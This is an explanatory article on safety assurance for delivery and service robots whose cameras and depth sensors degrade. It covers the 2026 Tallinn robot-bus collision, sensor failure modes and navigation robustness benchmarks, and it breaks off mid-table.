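# Safety assurance for mobile robots with imperfect cameras and depth sensors

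## What does it mean to assure a robot that may not see properly?

Mobile robots deliver groceries along pavements, clean supermarket floors and carry trays through restaurants and hospitals. Most move at roughly walking pace and steer using cameras and depth sensors, which measure how far away things are. Ordinary conditions make these sensors less reliable. Dusk, dirt on a lens and low sun degrade the camera image, and a glass door can return no usable distance. Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For these robots, the evidence has to cover periods when the sensors mislead the software, as well as risks to people who never agreed to be near the machine.

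### The collision in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot from the Estonian company Starship Technologies, working for the delivery platform Bolt, rolled onto a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn against a red light as a city bus approached. The Estonian public broadcaster's first English report, ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, says the driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell and the bus pushed the robot along the road. Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) describes footage from inside the bus that also shows people thrown from their seats.

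The count of "up to nine" injured is an early one from Tallinna Linnatransport (TLT), the municipal company that runs the bus. Nobody on board wanted an ambulance when the driver asked, and the bus continued its route. TLT later received one passenger's complaint about their health, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. TLT also said that the driver and other road users had confirmed the red light. The broadcaster's Estonian text, *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, mentions only that they noticed the robot approaching, but Starship's own explanation assumes the light was red.

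That explanation came from Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, and the fullest account of it is in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. He said it was dark and an illuminated billboard stood behind the traffic lights. From the robot's position, the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, which made them harder to tell apart. Aaviksoo added that no vehicles were approaching the robot, which may have influenced its decision to cross. That is hard to reconcile with the presence of the bus. Estonian rules require a delivery robot to make sure that a crossing is safe and to give way, so misreading a signal should not have been enough to put it in front of traffic. Starship has not explained whether the robot's software missed the bus or detected it but did not treat it as a reason to wait.

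Reports also disagree on whether anything was broken. In El Cronista's English text, Aaviksoo blames a "light sensor" that did not work properly. The Spanish version, *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó*, instead has *sensibilidad lumínica*, or sensitivity to light. The Estonian broadcaster's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi* mentions no failed part and quotes him saying that the improvements will be mainly to software. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, also mentions no failed part, only bright advertising boards and traffic lights. It is more likely that working cameras performed badly in that scene and that "light sensor" is a mistranslation, though Aaviksoo spoke before his company had finished its inquiry. Starship promised to share the outcome with the public and the police. Neither Starship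 nor the police appears to have published a finding. In late November 2026, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents, still linked to no document from a regulator or a court.

Accounts differ on what the robot did next. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," TLT board member Andrei Novikov told the broadcaster. Aaviksoo disputes this, saying that the robot contacted a back-office team, whose staff moved it out of the traffic to the kerb. He says it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes, by which time the bus had gone and no police or rescue vehicles were in view. El Cronista reports that the robot waited ten minutes before contacting the team, which would mean it spent that time in the road, but the Estonian text supports Aaviksoo's order of events. Novikov's and Aaviksoo's accounts conflict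 less than the headlines suggest, since the robot could have waited ten minutes and still left before the police arrived.

### From the lens to the wheels

A mobile robot repeats the same steps many times a second. Perception software turns sensor measurements into statements about the surroundings, such as "red lamp, twelve metres ahead" or "person, moving left". Planning software then chooses a path or decides to wait, and motion control converts that choice into wheel speeds and braking. If these parts can no longer be trusted, a fallback takes over, such as an emergency stop, a slow crawl or a call to a remote operator. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines this class of machines by the loop of perceiving, modelling and acting under continuous feedback. The feedback matters for safety because an early mistake changes what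 the robot senses and does next. For example, a robot that misreads a red lamp may drive into the road and take its next pictures from there.

An error at any link in the chain can cause a crash. In 2017 a Starship robot and a car collided on another Tallinn crossing. Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus* reports that, according to Starship's Allan Martinson, the sensor had detected the car and the robot drove on because it had right of way. The error there was in the planning rule. Starship's 2026 account places the first error a step earlier, in perception, where the software misinterpreted the camera image.

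The fallback in Tallinn took effect only after the impact. Aaviksoo told ERR News that office staff take control when a robot needs them but do not watch constantly, because with several thousand robots that is neither possible nor affordable. Something therefore has to alert them. A camera that goes black can easily trigger an alert, but a red light that the software has classed as green with high confidence will not. Much of the difficulty of assuring these robots comes from such cases.

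The sensors themselves differ in what they measure and how much interpretation they need.

A **camera** records brightness and colour at each point of a picture. It doesn't measure distances, so software has to infer them, along with everything else about the scene.

An **RGB-D camera** records a colour image and a distance for each pixel. The stereo kind has two lenses side by side and looks for the same point in both images. It calculates the point's distance from how many pixels the point shifts between them, since more distant points shift less. Other kinds measure how long infrared light takes to return, or project a pattern and measure how surfaces distort it.

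A **lidar** sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Many cheap units scan only a single horizontal plane, so they don't detect a table top above that plane.

A **contact bumper** is a switch behind a padded or sprung cover. Its great advantage is that its signal needs almost no interpretation, but it only triggers once the robot has touched something.

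### Safe, reliable, available

Engineers distinguish safety, reliability and availability, which people mix up in everyday speech. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a given time in given conditions. Availability is the share of time the system is ready to work, or uptime divided by uptime plus downtime.

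A robot can be safe, reliable or available without being all three. A robot that never leaves storage is safe but useless. One that reaches every customer on time for a year is reliable, but it could have run red lights on every trip. Precautions also reduce availability. Suppose that a robot halts whenever its picture looks doubtful, that it does so needlessly ten times an hour, and that each halt takes 30 seconds to clear. It then loses 300 seconds in every 3,600, about 8% of its working time. This gives the operator a commercial reason to make the check less sensitive, but a less sensitive check misses more real problems. Anyone who assures the robot has to ask how sensitive the check is, who chose that setting and on what evidence.

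Assurance usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Certification is narrower: a formal statement, usually by an independent body, that a product meets a named standard or law. A certified robot can still be poorly assured for a particular street at night if the standard contains no test that resembles those conditions.

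The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain: the places, light, weather, floors and people among which the robot should work. Starship changed its domain within days of the crash by taking the junction off its delivery routes for the length of its inquiry (*Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП*, 2026). That was a sensible first step, but it protects people only at that junction. If a lit billboard behind aligned signals caused the error, the hazard is a combination of conditions that other junctions may share. To protect people there, the company would have to describe the domain by its conditions and then find every crossing that has the hazardous combination.

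A safety function is one that people rely on to prevent harm, such as stopping when something presses the bumper. Steering round a chair is ordinary navigation. Standards set stricter requirements for safety functions and grade them for reliability. Whether something counts as a safety function should depend on what people rely on it to do. If a robot stays out of the path of a bus only because it reads the traffic light, then reading the light is a safety function, even if the engineers designed it as navigation software.

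A safe state is a condition the robot can enter in which it poses acceptably little danger. Often this means standing still, which designers like because stopping is simple. But stopping is not always safe. A legged robot that cuts its motors falls over, perhaps onto someone, and a wheeled robot that stops halfway over a crossing in the dark becomes an obstacle. Maria Pashkevich of the Estonian Transport Administration told ERR News that after an accident the operator must make sure the robot stops and poses no further danger to others. Those two requirements conflict in the middle of a carriageway, and Starship says its staff dealt with this by driving the robot to the kerb first. Pashkevich also said the operator must notify the emergency centre if someone has been injured and the operator can recognise this, for example through a camera. But someone looking through a small robot's cameras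 may well be unable to tell that passengers have fallen over inside a bus.

### Broken parts and working parts that cannot cope

The quarrel over the "light sensor" would be a footnote if the two readings called for the same response. They do not.

A fault is a defect in a component, such as a broken cable, a frozen image or a dead sensor. A performance limitation is a working component's inability to handle a situation, as when a depth camera faces clear glass. Sensor degradation covers both, along with dirt and ageing.

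Suppose first that a part had failed. The questions are then fairly traditional. How often does this part fail? Does the robot notice, and how quickly? What does it do in the meantime? Engineers answer with failure rates from the field or from endurance tests, and by breaking things on purpose: they unplug the camera, freeze its picture, and check that the robot stops. A second sensor of the same type helps a good deal, because two sound parts seldom die in the same minute. (Design mistakes, software bugs among them, are also defects but behave differently. Every copy carries them from the first day, so no failure rate of parts describes them.)

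Now suppose that every part worked. The camera's failure rate is then irrelevant. A second, identical camera would not have helped much either, since it would have recorded the same billboard behind the same lamps, though a different kind of sensor may help. The evidence has to show which arrangements of light, signals and background cause the software to make mistakes, how often the robot meets them, and whether anybody has looked for ones not yet on the list. This calls for tests across many conditions, a search for awkward combinations, and an operating domain that excludes the situations the robot cannot handle.

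Repeated success can also hide a robot's limitations. Aaviksoo said, in the agency report that appeared in Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026), that Starship's robots had already passed this junction more than 4,000 times. Taken at face value, the number shows that the robots could usually handle the junction. It doesn't show how many of those crossings took place in the dark, with the billboard lit, from an angle at which the signals lined up, and with a bus approaching, and perhaps very few did.

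### No fence, no training

Much of machine safety practice developed in factories, where the employer controls nearly everything that affects safety. A fence keeps people away from the robot, and opening its gate cuts the power. The workers are trained adults. The lighting is the same on every shift, and someone is assigned to clean the lens.

A home or a pavement offers none of this. A toddler may sit down in front of the robot or poke a finger into it. A frail person may break a hip after a nudge that would not hurt a factory worker. Pets are low, quick and often dark. Visitors have not read the manual, and the owner may move the furniture, hang a mirror or let the battery run out while the robot is on the stairs. The maker can write instructions, but a sound safety argument cannot depend on a two-year-old following them.

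Consent also differs, because a factory worker has at least taken the job and heard about the hazards, while the passengers in Tallinn had only boarded a bus. As far as the reports show, the robot touched none of them, and they fell because somebody else acted correctly to avoid it. The Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau explained that the passengers can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of fault, and that the insurer may recover the money from the robot's owner if the robot caused the accident. These rules settle who pays after an accident, but assurance is about whether the robot should have been at the crossing at all.

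### A robot for the calculations

Some of the questions ahead need numbers, and manufacturers seldom publish a full set, so the robot below is invented. It resembles a small indoor delivery robot but does not correspond to any actual product.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass | 30 kg |
| Top speed | 1.0 m/s |
| Vision | one stereo RGB-D camera |
| Focal length | 640 pixels |
| Distance between lenses | 5 cm |
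| Touch | one contact bumper |
| Reaction time | 0.3 s |
| Braking | 2 m/s² |

Its stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time it keeps moving at full speed and covers 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m. Its braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 1.0² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m. In total, it needs 0.55 m and 0.8 seconds to stop. Stopping distance increases sharply with speed. An AFP report of 2017, Seeker's *This Delivery Robot Is Learning to Master Crosswalks*, put the top speed of Starship's robots at around 6 km/h, or 1.67 m/s. At that speed the invented robot would need about 1.2 m.

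The camera calculates distance from the shift between its two pictures. Distance equals focal length times lens spacing divided by the shift in pixels, which here is 640 × 0.05 / shift, or 32 / shift, in metres. An object 1 m away shifts by 32 pixels, and one 4 m away by only 8.

At full speed the robot carries 15 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 1.5 kg bag of flour dropped from a metre. That figure is a fair starting point for judging a direct bump, but it doesn't account for the harm in Tallinn, where the energy came from the bus. The bumper cannot prevent a direct bump because it triggers only on contact. The robot then travels up to 55 cm if the signal takes the full 0.3 seconds to act, and up to 25 cm even if it acts instantly. To stop before hitting a person at full speed, the robot has to detect them from more than half a metre away, and only its camera can do that.

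## How do cameras and depth sensors fail in homes and streets?

The obvious worry about a robot's camera is that it will go black. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, give reason to worry more about cameras that keep running. They went through a road vehicle's camera part by part, from the lens to the image processor, and listed 26 ways it can fail. Twenty-four of these can leave the camera sending an altered picture. Only a dead image processor and water in the camera always mean no usable picture. (The list doesn't show how often each failure happens, because Ceccarelli and Secci had no data from which to rate the risks.)

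### Colour cameras

A camera pixel counts photons, or particles of light, and the count varies by chance. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, the count typically varies by the square root of that, 100, or 1%. At dusk the same pixel may collect only 100 photons, and the variation is then 10%, before the electronics add noise. The camera can amplify the weak signal, which also amplifies the noise, or it can lengthen the exposure. *Tuning depth cameras for best performance*, a guide from RealSense, whose depth cameras many robots carry, recommends adjusting the exposure first. Amplification may make the picture look better while making the depth measurements worse.

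A longer exposure causes more motion blur. Suppose the example robot turns at one radian (57 degrees) per second with a 33-millisecond exposure. With a focal length of 640 pixels, the scene shifts 640 × 1 × 0.033 = 21 pixels across the picture during the exposure. A chair leg 3 cm thick and 2 m away is only about 10 pixels wide, so it becomes a faint smear. In bright sun the exposure can drop to nearly 1 ms, according to RealSense, and the same turn then blurs the picture by less than a pixel.

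Strong light also disrupts automatic exposure, which keeps the picture's average brightness near a set level. If the sun comes into view, the camera darkens the whole picture and everything except the sun turns black. RealSense suggests measuring the average from only the lower half of the picture. The lit billboard in Tallinn could have had a milder effect of this kind, though Starship has not said so. Light bouncing between the glass elements inside a lens can also produce flare, a row of coloured spots that can cover whatever lies behind them.

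A raindrop on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft patch that hides or distorts part of the scene. Mist forms when a robot moves from a cold street into a heated lobby. A cloth removes both, but dust inside the lens takes longer to remove and sometimes needs a specialist. Images also go out of focus when the lens has shifted or an object is too near. RealSense's D400 cameras, for example, are in focus from 50 cm outwards and lose sharpness well below 20 cm. In all these cases, the perception software still produces output in the same form as when the image is clear.

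### Stereo depth

In a stereo camera, an error in matching the two pictures becomes an error in distance. With f for the focal length, B for the lens spacing and d for the shift, depth is z = f × B / d. A small matching error e changes the depth by about f × B × e / d². Substituting d = f × B / z gives:

depth error = z² × e / (f × B)

Depth error grows with the square of distance, so an object twice as far away has four times the error. Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017) derive the same formula in *Intel® RealSense™ Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* and put the matching error at about 0.1 pixel. They measured an error of 2.1 mm at 1 m and 8.0 mm at 2 m with Intel's R200 camera, close to the fourfold increase the formula predicts.

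For the example robot, f × B is 32, which gives these errors:

| Distance | Shift | Match off by 0.1 pixel | Match off by 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 m | 58 pixels | 1 mm | 1 cm |
| 1 m | 32 pixels | 3 mm | 3 cm |
| 2 m | 16 pixels | 1.3 cm | 13 cm |
| 4 m | 8 pixels | 5 cm | 50 cm |

The last column shows the error from a poor match, which a blank wall can cause. Even then, the error at stopping distance is only a centimetre. Ordinary stereo noise can spoil a route planned across a room, but it hardly affects a last-moment stop. At long range, a mismatch that makes an object seem further away also causes a larger error than an equal mismatch that makes it seem closer. If the software matches the object at 4 m with a shift of 9 pixels instead of 8, it computes 3.6 m; with 7 pixels it computes 4.6 m.

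Blank walls are difficult for stereo cameras because every patch of white looks like its neighbours. Many of these cameras therefore project infrared dots to add texture. RealSense's *Projectors for D400 Series Depth Cameras* reports a matching error of 0.07 to 0.11 pixel with the company's usual projectors, against 0.03 to 0.05 on a well-textured target with the projector off. The dots fade with distance. RealSense's tuning guide gives a range of about 3 m for white walls indoors, and 10 m with a filter that blocks visible light.

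Repeated patterns can be worse than blank surfaces because the software can find a clear but wrong match. If the example robot is 2 m from a wire grid with a 2 cm mesh, neighbouring wires are 640 × 0.02 / 2 = 6.4 pixels apart in the picture, and the correct shift is 16 pixels. If the software pairs a wire with its neighbour, the shift becomes 9.6 or 22.4 pixels and the computed distance becomes 3.3 m or 1.4 m. RealSense's cameras can discard a match when the second-best candidate scores nearly as well, which leaves a gap in the depth data instead of a wrong distance.

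Stereo also stops working below a minimum distance, because nearer objects shift more between the two images and the camera searches only a limited range of shifts. *Best-Known-Methods for Tuning Intel® RealSense™ D400 Depth Cameras for Best Performance* (Grunnet-Jepsen, Sweetser and Woodfill) gives this minimum as focal length times lens spacing divided by 126. For the example robot that is 32 / 126, or 25 cm, so a toddler sitting 20 cm in front of the parked robot is too close for the camera to measure. Halving the image resolution would halve the minimum distance but double the depth error everywhere else.

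Real cameras do not always match the formula. *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann, 2025) tests four models in a hallway on a flat surface, a plastic doll and ten household objects at distances of up to 4 m. At 2 m, the average reading from the RealSense D435, whose lenses are 5 cm apart like the example robot's, was off by 1.87%, or nearly 4 cm. At 4 m, the RealSense D455 was almost exactly right on average, but its readings scattered by 3.05%, or 12 cm. That is more than twice the 5 cm in the table, even though the D455's lenses are further apart than the example robot's. Beyond a metre, both RealSense models tended to overestimate the distance, which is the dangerous direction. The best of the four, the ZED 2, had scatter below 1.5 cm throughout, but it needs a computer with a graphics processor.

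Tests on flat surfaces can understate depth errors. The OAK-D Pro's depth points matched the tilt of the flat target to within 0.1 radian (6 degrees) at every distance, but its error on the doll, which is shaped more like a person, was about one radian (57 degrees) at long range. Rustler and colleagues also kept everything still under steady indoor light, so errors are likely to be larger on a moving robot.

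### Time-of-flight cameras and lidar

Light takes 6.7 nanoseconds to reach an object a metre away and return. A pulsed lidar times that trip directly, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. Many time-of-flight cameras measure the delay indirectly. Microsoft's *Azure Kinect DK depth camera* describes one that sends out infrared light whose brightness rises and falls steadily. The returning wave lags behind the outgoing one, and the lag, or phase, gives the distance.

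Suppose the brightness rises and falls 20 million times a second (20 MHz). One full cycle of lag then corresponds to 7.5 m of distance, and an object 2 m away produces a lag of 96 degrees. An object at 9.5 m also produces a reading of 96 degrees, because its lag is exactly one cycle longer. This is called range ambiguity. A higher frequency gives finer measurements, but the readings repeat over a shorter distance. At 100 MHz they repeat every 1.5 m, so the object at 2 m could also be at 0.5 m or 3.5 m. Cameras can resolve this by measuring at two frequencies. At 80 MHz the readings repeat every 1.875 m, so the candidates for the same object are 0.125, 2.0 and 3.875 m. The only distance below 9.5 m that fits both measurements is 2.0 m. With a single frequency, the error always makes a distant object appear nearer than it is, while with two, noise can lead the camera to select a candidate that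 is either too near or too far.

Multipath error occurs when light returns to the camera by several routes. In the corner of a room, some light goes straight to a wall and back, and some also bounces off the other wall. The pixel receives the sum. If the 20 MHz camera is 2 m from a wall, and a second route adds 2 m to the round trip and returns 30% as much light as the direct one, the combined wave lags by about 106.5 degrees instead of 96, and the camera computes a distance of 2.22 m. *Evaluation of the Azure Kinect and Its Comparison to Kinect V1* reports that corners make the camera mark pixels as invalid, which is better than returning a wrong distance. *Indoor 3D Reconstruction of Buildings via Azure Kinect RGB-D Camera* found distortion where walls meet the floor that persisted after lens calibration, and multipath is a probable cause.

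Pixels at the edge of an object have a similar problem, since each receives light from both the object and the background. *Evaluation of the Azure Kinect and Its Comparison to Kinect V1* tested the camera on a 4 mm thick plate in front of a wall, and the points along the plate's rim appeared outside the plate. Engineers call these misplaced points flying pixels. For a robot, they can blur the outline of a chair leg or make a narrow gap look blocked.

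Time-of-flight cameras do well on plain surfaces. *Evaluating the Accuracy of the Azure Kinect and Kinect v2* cites an earlier test of the Kinect v2 in which readings of a white wall 1.2 m away scattered by 2 to 5 mm. The stereo formula gives an error of 4.5 mm for the example robot at that distance with a good match, but the time-of-flight camera doesn't need texture on the wall to be this accurate.

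### Glass, mirrors, chrome, black cloth and sunlight

All these sensors rely on light that comes back from the obstacle's surface. Clean glass lets most light through, so a stereo camera matches the furniture behind a glass door and computes the distance to the furniture instead of the door. A laser beam also mostly passes through, and the small part that reflects returns to the sensor only if the beam hits the glass at almost a right angle. Rustler and colleagues found that a transparent spray bottle was among the hardest of their household objects to measure, and they thought the table visible through it had probably helped. Delivery robots in Chicago have hit glass bus shelters.

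A mirror makes a depth sensor report the distance to something that is not there. A robot 1 m from a full-length mirror sees another robot 2 m away with open floor in between, and its depth readings agree with the image. Chrome table legs act as curved mirrors, so their highlights appear at slightly different points on the leg in the left and right images, which makes the stereo match wrong. The legs also reflect most of a laser beam away from the sensor.

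Black cloth can absorb the light that an active sensor sends out. According to an answer in the support thread *SR305*, named after a RealSense camera that projects a pattern, this leaves empty areas in the depth image. A stereo camera may still measure depth there if the room is bright enough to show folds and seams. Some fabrics that look black reflect infrared well, so appearance is a poor guide to which ones will cause the problem.

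The evidence on sunlight conflicts. RealSense claims in its tuning guide that most depth cameras get dramatically worse in the sun, while its own stereo models improve because sunlight makes their images less noisy and brings out more texture. *Event Spectroscopy* (2025), which presents a rival sensor, tested a RealSense camera in a dim scene before and after turning on bright external lighting. With the lighting on, depth error rose by 44% when the camera's dot projector was in use and by 56% when it wasn't, while two time-of-flight cameras performed about as well as before. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, also rates time-of-flight cameras as good in varying light, and identifies structured-light cameras, which project a pattern, as the type that struggles.

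Part of the disagreement probably comes from where the light falls. Sunshine that falls evenly on rough paving helps a stereo camera, but sun in the lens does not, nor does sun on a plain wall, where it washes out the projected dots. Sunlight can also affect indoor robots. In *sunlight interfering even when mostly blocked*, a post on RealSense's support forum, Theuws complained that a depth camera meant for a school sports room showed almost nothing beyond 2.5 m by day, though it measured the wall clearly at night. Support staff blamed infrared from the sun. This is only one user's report, but a hospital corridor with large windows could have the same conditions every afternoon.

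### Missing, wrong or late

For the robot's software, the cause of a failure matters less than what arrives. Data can be missing, wrong but plausible, or late.

Missing data is the easiest failure to recognise. A robot can detect a black frame or a block of zeros in the depth image and slow down. But software can hide the gap. RealSense's software has a hole-filling option, which the company suggests for photography, that guesses missing distances from neighbouring pixels. If the hole is a black trouser leg in front of a distant wall, the software fills it with the wall's distance, and the person disappears from the depth image. A mapping program that counts unmeasured space as free floor has the same effect. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for navigation software, imitates glass with depth values that are either missing or too large. Either error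 can lead the robot to drive into a glass door.

Wrong but plausible data is the worst failure because nothing prompts the robot to be careful. RealSense advises that for autonomous robots false depth is "much worse than no depth", and gives the example of a robot that crosses lava on stepping stones. It recommends a setting that keeps only high-confidence distance measurements, but warns that too strict a setting can discard a real obstacle. The stricter setting is therefore safer only if the robot treats the additional gaps in the data as possible hazards.

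Late data was correct when it was captured, but the scene has since changed. At 1 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds 10 cm to the stopping distance. One dropped frame at 30 frames a second adds only about 3 cm, which hardly matters, but a frozen picture can be serious. Suppose the picture freezes when a person is standing 2 m ahead. The robot must begin stopping at least 0.55 m from the person, so after 1.45 seconds a collision is unavoidable, while the software still places the person 2 m away. Some filters deliberately keep old data at individual pixels. RealSense's "persistence" option keeps a pixel's last valid distance after new ones stop arriving, for a set time or indefinitely.

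The direction of an error matters too. A phantom obstacle makes the robot stop or go round, which usually only delays it. If the robot misses a real obstacle, its only remaining protection is the bumper. Average error figures hide this difference because a reading 10 cm too near counts the same as one 10 cm too far. Rustler and colleagues' formula for average error drops the sign, and they report the tendency to overestimate only in their discussion. At the top of a staircase, the dangerous direction reverses because a reading that is too near can make the drop look like more floor.

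### Slow changes

Sensors also get worse over months. A stereo camera depends on the exact positions of its two lenses. In its self-calibration guide for the D400 series, RealSense says extreme temperature cycles, shock and vibration can cause drift by shifting a lens microscopically or bending the bar that holds the pair. Flat walls usually become gradually bumpier in the depth image, until the camera starts failing to match points between its two views and holes appear.

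Drift can also shift every distance while leaving the depth image smooth, which gives less warning. If one lens turns towards the other by 0.09 degrees, its camera image moves sideways by about one pixel, and the example robot's distances at 4 m are wrong by half a metre. If the lens tips up or down instead, the rows of the two camera images no longer line up and matches fail, so the fault is easier to notice. RealSense's guide shows a milder real case, in which a D435's distances were wrong by 1.2% near 1 m until recalibration reduced the error to about 0.2%.

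The camera can check part of this by itself. RealSense's health check needs no special target and returns a number that should stay below 0.25. According to the self-calibration guide, the camera is essentially unusable above 1, but RealSense's *Best Known Methods for Optimal Camera Performance over Lifetime* (2021) counts 0.75 as a fail. The company calls these numbers guidelines, so a robot maker has to choose and justify its own limit. The check mainly concerns noise. To correct a general offset in distance, the calibration routine needs a target at a known distance, which a robot working in someone's kitchen does not normally have.

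Other changes are smaller or easier to see. Time-of-flight cameras drift as they warm up. The Azure Kinect takes 50 to 60 minutes to settle, but *Indoor 3D Reconstruction of Buildings* puts the effect at about 2 mm, too little to matter to a delivery robot. Scratches spread bright light across the picture, so a scratched lens may pass a workshop check and then fail when facing a low sun. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, group the causes of camera degradation into manufacturing variation, change over time, usage, environment and interaction with the rest of the machine. They exclude causes that only slow or drop frames because these don't alter the picture itself, which would leave out most late data on a moving robot.

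### One cause, two sensors

A second sensor helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Suppose two sensors are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or 12 minutes in 2,000 hours of operation. But if half of each sensor's downtime comes from low sun that blinds both at once, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or 10 hours.

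An RGB-D camera can lose colour and depth together because it measures both from one housing. Low sun can wash out the colour image and swamp the infrared depth measurement at the same time. The lenses often share a protective window, so rain, mist or a greasy hand can cover all of them, and one loose cable or weak power supply cuts off both measurements. For the D415, RealSense suggests taking the colour image from the left lens of the stereo pair so that it lines up exactly with the depth image, but dirt on that lens then spoils both.

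Some causes of failure also tend to occur together. Shahbeigi and colleagues list pairs such as scratches with obstructions, and vibration with a sensor that has moved out of place. Ceccarelli and Secci mention a rarer link, in which a lidar's laser damages a camera's image sensor and leaves bright lines across the picture. So two sensors can fail together even if they work on different principles.

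Using sensors that work on different principles helps against some causes of failure. A time-of-flight camera can measure a blank wall that a stereo camera cannot, and a stereo camera with some daylight may be able to measure a black coat that returns no infrared. Neither is reliable at a clean glass door, because both depend on light that passes through it. An ultrasonic sensor, which times echoes of sound, can detect the glass.

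## How badly does navigation software do when its sensors degrade?

Nearly all published measurements of how degraded sensors affect navigation come from simulated homes, and the results range from no loss of performance to complete failure. One system reached its target in half of its runs with clean sensor data, but in none after testers added noise to its distance readings. Another system's success rate fell by only six percentage points under the same kind of noise. These tests are good at exposing weak software, but they measure whether a robot reaches its target, not whether it hurts anyone on the way.

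### How a robustness benchmark works

The simulator contains a 3D model of a home. Each test run puts the robot at a starting point and gives it a goal, which may be a position, a type of object such as a television, or a written instruction such as "go past the sofa and stop by the kitchen table". At every step, the simulator renders what the robot's camera would see, and the navigation software either makes a small move, typically 25 cm forward or a turn of 15 or 30 degrees, or stops. The run ends when the software stops or reaches the step limit, often 300 or 500.

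Testers first do every run with clean images. They then repeat the runs with a filter that corrupts what the simulator sends to the software, for example by blurring the picture, blacking out frames or adding noise to the distances. The home, the starting point and the goal stay the same, so a consistent drop in performance comes from the corruption.

Three numbers usually summarise the results. The simplest is the success rate:

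success rate = successful runs / all runs

Success means stopping close enough to the goal. The required distance is 20 cm in one test described below and 3 m in several others.

Success weighted by path length, or SPL, also takes account of detours:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ S × L* / max(L, L*)

N is the number of runs, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the distance the robot travelled, and L* is the length of the shortest possible route. A robot that reaches its goal but travels 10 m when the shortest route is 8 m scores 0.8 for that run.

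The retention score compares corrupted runs with clean ones:

retention = (1/K) × Σ (m_k / m_0)

Here m_0 is the clean result (either success rate or SPL), m_k is the result under corruption k, and K is the number of corruptions. If a robot succeeds in 60% of clean runs, 45% with blur and 30% with noise, its retention is (0.75 + 0.50) / 2, or about 0.63. Retention doesn't measure how well the robot performs in clean runs, so a robot that finds its goal in one run out of ten, with or without corruption, gets a perfect 1.0.

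### RobustNav

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test in *ROBUSTNAV* (2021). They trained robots in simulated apartments and tested them in 15 others. Their seven visual corruptions were low light, motion blur, defocus, speckle noise, a cracked lens, a narrower field of view, and dirt or droplets on the lens. Four more corruptions affected movement: constant errors in the size of each move, random errors, a drift to one side, and a motor failure that left the robot unable to turn in one direction.

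A robot with only a colour camera, navigating to given coordinates, succeeded in 98.8% of clean runs. At the worst severity setting, its success rate was 95.7% with motion blur, 94.4% in low light, 67.4% with speckle noise and 33.6% with spatter. Motor failure cut success to 20.6%. Searching for an object was harder even in clean runs, with a success rate of 31.1%, which spatter reduced to 6.8%.

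Adding a depth sensor greatly improved performance, with the robot heading for coordinates succeeding in 98.9% of runs despite the spatter. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that additional sensors can make navigation more robust. However, the depth readings stayed clean throughout these runs, whereas a splash on an RGB-D camera can spoil both colour and depth.

The corruptions ranked differently in severity when applied to ordinary image recognition. Speckle noise did the most damage to a standard image classifier, cutting its accuracy from 69.8% to 7.8%, while spatter cut it to 19.7%. But spatter impaired the robot's navigation far more than speckle noise did. A maker who tests only the recognition software could therefore prepare the robot for the wrong corruption.

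With degraded sensors, collisions generally increased, and robots searching for an object often stopped in the wrong place or failed to stop when they reached it. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues made the simulator stop the robot as soon as it reached the object, success rose by 7.1 points in clean runs and by 13.9 points with defocus and drift combined. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a robot that follows instructions. Corrupted images reduced its success rate much more than they reduced the share of runs in which it passed close to the target.

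### NavTrust

NavTrust, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, also corrupts depth readings. Of the seven systems it covers, ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid follow written instructions, while VLFM, L3MVN, WMNav and PSL search for an object. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL use only colour images, and the other four also use depth.

The eight colour corruptions are motion blur, low light with sensor noise, low light without it, spatter, lens flare, defocus, a black disc over the middle of the picture, and randomly blacked-out frames. The four depth corruptions are random noise, missing data, multipath echoes and quantisation, which rounds distances to coarse steps. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, Jiang and colleagues used 0.5 for the object searches and for RxR, a collection of long, detailed instructions, and 0.6 for R2R, whose instructions are shorter.

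Defocus, flare and spatter lowered success by 6 to 7 points on average. Blacked-out frames lowered it by 22 to 27 points for the three colour-only systems and 15 for ETPNav, but did not affect L3MVN. Low light with sensor noise caused larger drops for some systems, about 29 points for NaVid and 31 for PSL. VLFM performed best with degraded colour images, with a retention of 0.94. NaVid and Uni-NaVid had retentions of 0.62 and 0.64 on RxR.

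Bad depth produced a different ranking:

| System | Clean | Noise | Missing data | Multipath | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 25% | 34% | 51% |
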